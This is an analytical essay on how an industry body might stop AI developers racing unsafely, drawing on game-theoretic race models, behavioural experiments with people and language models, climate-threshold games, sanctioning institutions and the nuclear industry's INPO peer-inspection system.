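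These lags are hard to convert into months. One unit of time is how long it takes profits to grow 2.7-fold when both firms race and nothing goes wrong. If that took a year, the longest tolerable lag would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. But the example's discount rate would then make a dollar due in a year worth five cents today, a far steeper discount than most companies apply. The numbers show how steeply the tolerable lag falls as the hazard falls, but they are a poor guide to how often anyone should inspect a laboratory.

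The assumption that a hidden model does no harm before release is also doubtful. It fits the risk of customers misusing a model better than the risk of a developer losing control of one inside its own laboratory. If internal models are dangerous, a secret race exposes everyone to risk before rivals know anything has changed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten or remove the lag. Good monitoring makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model however short the lag is.

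### Who stops first

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), gives a reason to worry about monitoring that is only fairly good. Two firms advance at full speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The risk ends when both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level of capability at which it would stop even if it expected its rival to make no further progress. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will see it and follow.

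If the news travels slowly, the first firm to stop falls behind its rival while the danger continues. In the main example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, and in that equilibrium a disaster is certain to happen eventually. Other equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so the worst outcome is possible but not inevitable when news is slow.

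Faster detection can help or hinder coordination when each firm thinks its rival may never stop, whatever happens. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on a date they know in advance. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it undermines the common date, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and it loses little by waiting when confirmation is quick.

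In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, both can stop on a common date. If it takes between 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again. A body that improved its inspections step by step could therefore pass through a stage at which its members cooperated less than before. An 8 per cent chance is enough only because a safe stop in the example is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing, so these figures aren't estimates of how much trust AI developers need.

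Firms also need some trust in each other, however good the monitoring is. Even with instant detection, firms in the example race to disaster if they think the chance that a rival is willing to stop is below about 5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stops are permanent. If firms could lift a pause, they could threaten to resume, which might support either stopping earlier or racing for longer. Fudenberg and Koh leave that case to later work.

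### More than two firms

Both models have two firms, while several companies compete at the frontier of AI. A standard result about price agreements shows why numbers matter. Suppose n companies share a market worth 1 each period by keeping prices high. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 1 for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If d is the weight that companies put on the next period relative to this one, keeping to the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − d). This is at least 1 only if

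d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two companies can sustain the agreement if d is at least 0.5. Three need about 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The threshold rises because, with more members, each has a smaller share of the market to protect and more to gain by breaking the agreement.

A period here is the time it takes to notice a breach and respond, so faster detection can make up for a larger number of companies. If companies give next month 95 per cent of the weight of this month, two of them can sustain the agreement if they notice and respond to a breach within about 13 months, but five must do so within about four. The weight on the future also has to reflect the chance that the race will end. If each month brings a 10 per cent chance that some company gains an unbeatable lead or causes a disaster, the monthly value of d can't exceed 0.9, however patient the companies are.

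AI developers differ from these price-setters in ways that make an agreement both easier and harder to keep. A developer that speeds up doesn't take the whole market overnight, so it is less tempted to cheat. But the others may hesitate to punish a cheat by racing, because that would raise the risk for everybody, including themselves, whereas a price war benefits customers. The values of 0.5 and 0.8 therefore don't carry over to AI, though the reason that larger groups find agreements harder probably does.

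There is an exception when all firms can observe each other instantly. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for this case extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, down to a last firm that also prefers to stop. This requires every firm to find stopping worthwhile once the others have stopped, so the result would fail if a single developer did not.

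More firms can also make each one less careful, as in several of the simpler models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In the model, mergers, limits on resources and devices that commit companies to a course of action can each help in some circumstances. A coordinating body would be one such commitment device, and it would have to bind its members to a division of resources between speed and safety that each would otherwise abandon.

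The number of firms matters most when some stay outside the body. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, and tests a ceiling on the risk that the leader may take. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. If the follower races in parallel, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 per cent, and the follower's contribution grows from 13 to 47 percentage points. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how computing power grows, but the reversal shows that a body could reduce the risk from its own members while increasing the risk to the world.

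### Does knowing about rivals help?

In all these models, restraint depends on seeing what rivals do. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know one another's skill. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that, even in a race without retaliation, whether this knowledge increases risk-taking depends on how strongly a small lead determines who wins.

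One extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model has two states developing a dangerous military technology, and adds luck. A state whose score is k ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 65 per cent when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader always wins.

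Publishing capabilities still makes close rivals cut safety, but states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where rivals strongly dislike losing, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

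Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, however, sped up the race by showing the Americans that their rival was only just ahead and that they could still win, and they revived a satellite programme that had been drifting. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit the categories of their model, so the cases are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for testing it.

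Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. Physicists published freely on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and they grew more secretive as the way to build one became clearer. If AI follows the same course, publishing who is ahead would be fairly harmless early on and most dangerous near the end.

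In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose a level of safety once and can't revise it, so a state can use information about its rival only to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and each holds back because it expects the other to respond. The models therefore disagree mostly because of timing. Both let competitors see each other's capability, but that information deters a breach only if a rival has time to respond to the breach. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly note in their conclusion that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because states can make their own behaviour depend on what others do.

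A race can unfold over time and still leave no room for deterrence. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that see each other's technical knowledge in every period. Each decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better, and it can choose a weaker version that it understands well or the most powerful one it can build. Observation doesn't restrain either state, because knowledge grows at a fixed rate and there is no secret acceleration to detect. The breach that matters is a deployment, which may end the race before the other state can respond. In one set of examples, an attempt with the more advanced version produces either a winner or a disaster 95 per cent of the time.

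Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. When the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is capable enough to win by taking risks, catching up reduces the danger, because the laggard can then achieve the same performance with a system it understands better. When rivalry is milder, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, catching up makes the race more dangerous. A body that shared technical knowledge to keep its members level could therefore help or harm, depending on how desperate the weaker members were.

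*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that rivals settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. When temptation is in the middle range, each rival holds back only if it expects the other to, so expectations affect their behavior even where observation can't deter them.

Which model fits AI depends on how the race ends. Frontier developers release models repeatedly and earn money from each, which gives rivals time to notice and respond, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the last stage came down to one decisive system, as Askell and colleagues worried it might, monitoring that had worked for years could fail when it mattered most. An industry body could reduce the risk that publicity creates by having inspectors report whether each member is keeping to the agreed pace, without publishing a ranking. Members would learn of a breach but not how close they were to overtaking one another.

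Information can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. When the rewards of supremacy are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

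### What a coordinating body could move

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, with no coordinating body, inspectors, fines or membership rules. Both firms know the hazard and the speed of safety progress, and they agree on both. The model can show how the firms' behaviour changes when one of its quantities changes, but not whether an industry body could bring about that change.

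The easiest quantity for a body to change is the monitoring lag, which it can shorten by inspecting internal models before release. It could also raise g, the speed of safety progress, by pooling its members' safety research. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.28, and when g is 0.7, pacing can be sustained whatever the lag. Faster safety progress lets careful firms advance faster, so they gain less by racing. But it doesn't remove the danger of a race, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, always racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

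Safety research could have the opposite effect if it lowers the hazard, meaning the danger of outrunning the threshold, without moving the threshold itself. In the example, a fall in the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 would take the firms below the lower cutoff of 0.5, where they can no longer sustain pacing. They would race, and the smaller hazard, if it lasted forever, would still end in a disaster that pacing would have avoided entirely. Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version when each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back until they are level or have mastered the technology. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could thus make a disaster more likely overall. A body that funded safety research would do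 better to support work that lets members advance safely than work that only makes it less dangerous to outrun the threshold.

An industry body could also change what firms expect their rivals to do. Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and in the example the firms gain 16 per cent by moving from racing to pacing. A public commitment with a common starting date might be enough to move them, provided monitoring is good enough to keep them there. Below the lower cutoff, reassuring firms about their rivals would not help.

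A body would have much less influence over α and β, which depend on how customers reward better models. A flat levy on profits would not change the firms' choices, since it shrinks every payoff in the same proportion. A levy whose rate rose with profit could work, because the profits firms keep would grow more slowly. If that growth were a fifth slower, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.4 and 0.8, and pacing would become possible at lower hazards. A body also could not do much about impatience, which Gan separates from two other sources of pressure to race: the risk that each company imposes on the rest and the contest to be first. The hazard depends on the technology, although a body could change its members' beliefs about the hazard.

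In these models, persuading members that the danger is greater usually favours restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh describe an exception. Suppose a dangerous technology, once built, goes on threatening everyone even after all firms stop. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from going further. Firms that already expect a high chance of losing everything have less to protect, so a higher background risk can prolong the race. To encourage restraint in this case, a warning would need to be about how much the next step would add to the risk.

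Finally, the agreement that is best for the firms may not be the safe one. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm's own progress is profitable enough (α greater than r plus the hazard), two firms can both do better than pacing by taking turns to develop beyond the safety threshold. Each accepts the risk during its rival's turn because it will get a turn of its own. The condition doesn't hold in the worked example, where r alone exceeds α. Where it does hold, a body run purely for its members' benefit could coordinate them on a schedule of risks that the public would not accept.

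## Experiments with people and AI models in race games

In the models described so far, developers follow their payoffs or copy whoever earns more. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, and whether a clear limit, a chance to talk or the power to punish changes what they do.

### People racing in pairs

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company racing for "technological supremacy", and the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Safe carried a cost, so Unsafe also paid more in that round: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. After the fifth round, each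 round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices put a player's own winnings at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and a player who lost the race faced none.

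From the second round on, players chose Safe 36 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 44 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that they would be. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The gap between the 10 per cent version and the others is hard to interpret, because the researchers added the 10 per cent version later and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

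Many people rushed at a risk of 90 per cent, even though two players who always choose Unsafe expect 6.8 units each and two who are always careful expect 59. This may be partly because a single Unsafe choice can be enough to win. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, it wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of 99. This is at most part of the explanation, since players chose Unsafe far more than once per race. But it suggests a problem with fines proportional to the number of breaches, because the first breach may still be worth the fine when a tiny lead decides everything.

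Players responded more to their rivals than to the level of risk. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high right after a rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. The link was weaker and just missed statistical significance in Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, which adjusts for each pair's general tendency to rush.

The evidence for the falling-behind effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is significant only if the analysis also accounts for first-round choices. Among players whose own last move was Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those in front more likely to choose Unsafe again. Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be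 confirmed in a new experiment.

Players could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so there was no monitoring lag, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that good monitoring makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. However, nobody could make an agreement or impose a penalty, so the experiment did not test a coordinating body. A setback also hurt only the player who had rushed, and the maximum bonus was £5.

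### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven AI language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Safe 44 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 83 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 17 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (78 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (67 per cent) also chose Safe more often than people did.

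The models differed just as much in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of Safe choices for the five models with published figures at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% |
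| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% |

Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. On average, GPT-5.4-nano played much like people, but for different reasons. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was a poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied far more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people's races included all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

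Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using the two OpenAI models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano chose Safe 84, 73 and 78 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 16, 13 and 16 per cent. Neither showed the steady decline in Safe choices that several of the theoretical models would predict. This is weak evidence against those theoretical models, because adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of AI model, risk and group size. Pham and colleagues ran no matching two-company races, and Domingos and Han tested people only in pairs, so neither experiment shows the effect of adding a third company.

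It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven models, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Describing a company's executive in the instructions as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious also raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who used language models to test an industry body's rules could therefore get very different results by changing the model or the description.

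### A shared disaster

An AI disaster could hurt many people besides the developer that caused it. Climate researchers have studied such shared disasters with a game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people start with €40 each and have ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. In each round, a player gives nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps their remaining money. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

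A player who gives a fair share keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. Cooperation is therefore a bad deal at 10 per cent and a very good one at 90. Yet even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups reached the target. Much as in a stag hunt, each player is unsure what the others will give.

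Players in that game got their reward quickly. In a later experiment led by Milinski, people cooperated less when they had to wait weeks for the reward, and even less when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. The situation of an AI developer that slows down is closer to the later experiment, because the developer gives up income now for safety that mostly benefits other people, some of them not yet born.

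### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten and let each buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

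When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Half of the 20 groups did not know the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference. When the number of chips they needed could be anything from 100 to 200, 16 of 20 groups bought so few that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

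*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment that varied the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range ten chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That saves the buyer €1.50 on average, so the chip is worth buying when the others do their part. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip saves only €0.75 on average, which is less than it costs. The game has a cooperative equilibrium when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips and is a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

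| Chips needed | Protection from one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, while every group in the 140-to-160 version was certain to suffer it. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper so closely that the two papers probably share these groups. Those rows therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence.

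In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the threshold and 42 per cent when they didn't, so the effect replicated but was smaller than in the single-round games. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Vague warnings didn't help, but precise ones raised contributions. Groups given a precise warning had a 61 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, though the improvement over 42 per cent was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each version.

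Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. They collected about $124 on average, $2 per player short of the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

Nobody knows which level of AI capability is dangerous, and estimates vary widely, so developers are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. If danger might begin anywhere in a wide range, each new model adds only a little to the chance of disaster, while the income from releasing it is large and immediate. Each release can look worthwhile to the company making it, even if all the releases together are not. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, know exactly where their safety threshold lies.

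This makes it less likely that a coordinating body could succeed just by pooling research on where the danger begins. In the chip game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made no difference to whether groups avoided the loss. Slightly better knowledge might not help with AI either, and much better knowledge might come only when developers are already close to the danger.

A body could instead choose its own limit, such as a score on an agreed test, and penalise members that exceed it. Developers would then know what triggers the penalty, even if they didn't know the danger point. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend a similar approach for the climate, and point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The behaviour of Hurlstone and colleagues' groups suggests that members would be tempted to set the limit at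 their best guess of the danger point rather than safely below it.

In the chip game, some players can make up for others who give too little, but a single AI developer could cause a disaster however careful the rest are. This could make cooperation harder, because one breach matters more, or easier, because no developer can rely on others' restraint to cancel out its own risk. The finding about the size of the loss may not apply to AI. In the game, every loss between €10 and €20 was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the group, whereas some AI developers may doubt that there would be a disaster at all.

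### What talking adds

All the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could exchange proposals and pledges, but how much this helped seems to have depended on the game. With a known threshold, they pledged 14.7 chips each in the 2012 experiment and bought 15.1. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, they pledged more, 15.8 chips, but bought only 7.7. Barrett and Dannenberg found from a questionnaire that these students made proposals to encourage others to give. An industry body that only held meetings could likewise get ambitious promises but very little restraint.

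Talking can help a lot when a group already has a good reason to cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which players knew how much their group had to give to avoid disaster. Three members of each group began by giving nothing, and the other three gave the maximum. Without communication, the groups kept roughly to that pattern. When players could make non-binding pledges, those who had given nothing signalled that they would make up for it, and many more groups avoided disaster.

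In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about how players felt and what they expected improved the results, mainly because cooperative players kept contributing when their group had fallen behind. Committed free riders ignored the messages. For an AI industry body, even one developer that behaved this way could be enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

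### Joining a group that can punish

A voluntary body with real penalties has to persuade companies to accept them. In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to join a community whose members could punish them. The 84 participants played in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. Each round, every player first chose between a community with rewards and punishments and one without. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In the community with rewards and punishments, players could then spend one token either to take three from another member or to give another member one.

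People were reluctant to join the community with punishments at first, but by the last round 93 per cent had chosen it. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results in five laboratories met every test the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up in the community with punishments, short of the 75 per cent required, and they didn't earn significantly more there. In Warsaw, 83 per cent joined it, but they didn't earn significantly more either. Contributions were clearly higher with punishments in all seven laboratories. The pandemic forced the researchers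 to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so the replication provides little evidence about people outside Europe.

Punishment can also use up much of the gain from the cooperation it protects. According to *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), penalties that people impose on one another are often very costly, but groups need far fewer of them when members can move between groups and agree beforehand on how they ought to behave. This is a reason for an industry body to settle what counts as taking care before it starts fining developers.

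Companies might be slower to join than the players were. A player could join the community with punishments for one round and leave in the next, and had a starting balance of 1,000 tokens to absorb any penalties. A frontier developer would have to convince investors who have paid for rapid growth, and it might not regain a lost lead by leaving later.

The biggest difference is what outsiders can get without joining. In Gürerk and colleagues' game, members shared their pot only with one another, so people who stayed out missed the gains from cooperation. An AI developer that stayed out would still benefit if the members' caution prevented a disaster, and it could take customers from the members while they held back. To attract members as the experimental community did, an AI body would need to offer something outsiders couldn't have, such as access to large customers, insurance or computing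 power.

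## Nuclear power: a case where operators policed one another

American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since the early 1980s, and insurance is one reason they remain members. They accept closer scrutiny from their peers than from the government. But they had much less reason to race than AI developers do, so their success is limited evidence about AI.

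The accident that led to INPO began on 28 March 1979, when several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Part of a reactor core melted. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, the operators might have avoided the accident simply by closing a faulty valve, if they had known that valves of the same kind had failed before. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since, according to INPO's own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission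 (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US government commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes a system that then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

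The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how well the plant found and corrected its own mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as ticking boxes. The visiting peers also took good ideas back to their own plants.

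Since 2021, INPO has concentrated on weaker plants and relied more on continuous data for the others. Just under 70 per cent of plants now need only the lowest level of attention, according to INPO executive Jeff Place (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The work still takes many people. INPO has about 375 staff, including those on loan, and expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

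Each site receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 per cent had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Every year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and others might offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The public never sees the grades. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if the grades were public, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether bad grades predict trouble.

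The grades affect what utilities pay for insurance. Most utilities insure against damage and lost power at their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that leaves INPO must show the insurer how it will arrange equivalent oversight. None had left, and *Changing Business as Usual* expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from one that did. The commentator Devanney concludes that membership is voluntary only in theory. Suspension, INPO's final sanction, would be fairly mild if it didn't put this insurance at risk.

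Even with these powers, discipline could be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. The company's leaders kept their jobs until 1988, when INPO helped to remove them after the plant had shut down. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that rivals respond as soon as they see a breach, but at Peach Bottom the industry took more than three years to act on its inspectors' findings.

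### The regulator in the background

The NRC checks that plants obey federal rules, and INPO grades them against standards that often go further. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that a utility hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC learns of it. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks trouble with the NRC, which can close plants it considers unsafe.

Electric utilities did much worse when they policed themselves without strong regulation. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts how they opposed government rules on toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan instead, while the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. This is only one case, but it involves the same industry that made INPO work.

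A successful industry body may also weaken the regulator it depends on. In April 2026, the NRC was planning to reduce inspections at power plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

### Why operators cared about one another's safety

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry changed, Joseph Rees argues that an accident at one plant threatened every operator, because the public and the government would turn against nuclear power as a whole. He calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation", in which the industry holds its members to shared standards. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan supports his view of the threat. According to Camacho, it halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States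 and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power.

A simple example shows why this gives operators a reason to inspect one another. Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible 10 and each of 25 other companies 2. A precaution that costs 1 would cut the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. It saves the company only 0.5 on average, so the company skips it. But it saves the other companies 2.5 in total, so they would gain by insisting on the precaution, or even by paying for it. Shared downside, which Askell and colleagues count among the factors that favour cooperation, may therefore do little to make a company careful until its peers can put pressure on it.

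The Price-Anderson Act may have strengthened this mutual dependence. It limits what an operator must pay after an accident, and Devanney argues that it also made operators insure one another.

Utilities also lost little business by helping a weak plant. When they founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and charged prices that regulators had approved. A well-run plant in another region took no customers from them, and a utility couldn't get ahead of rivals by skimping on safety. INPO had to overcome complacency and poor management, but it didn't have to persuade any utility to give up a competitive lead.

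### What improved, and what else could explain it

The industry's record improved. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor in the 1980s produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91 per cent and usually had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. According to INPO's account in the NRC report, exposure was still close to its record low at the end of 2024, although emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024.

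It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But a model cannot fully replace that comparison, because other things changed too.

Regulation is the most obvious rival explanation. The accident led to more rules and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after controlling for many other differences. Longer reviews may not have caused the better record, but the result fits the view that government oversight helped.

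Better technology also contributed. In the 1980s, leaking and ruptured tubes in steam generators caused several significant events and reduced plants' output. The industry's research institute issued detailed guidance on testing the tubes, and from 1996 INPO visited plants to check how well they were managing the problem. Technical progress and peer review worked together in cases like this, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

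Some of the extra output also came from changes in ownership. When utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that competed in open electricity markets, output at those reactors rose by about 10 percentage points. That would account for roughly 5 points of the average reactor's 28-point improvement.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) finds that American plants are considerably more reliable than those in other highly developed economies, including some that opened their electricity markets earlier and more fully. INPO could be the reason, but so could the NRC or something else about the American industry. INPO probably helped, since it persuaded several companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, but nobody has shown how much it helped.

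### Did competition make plants less safe?

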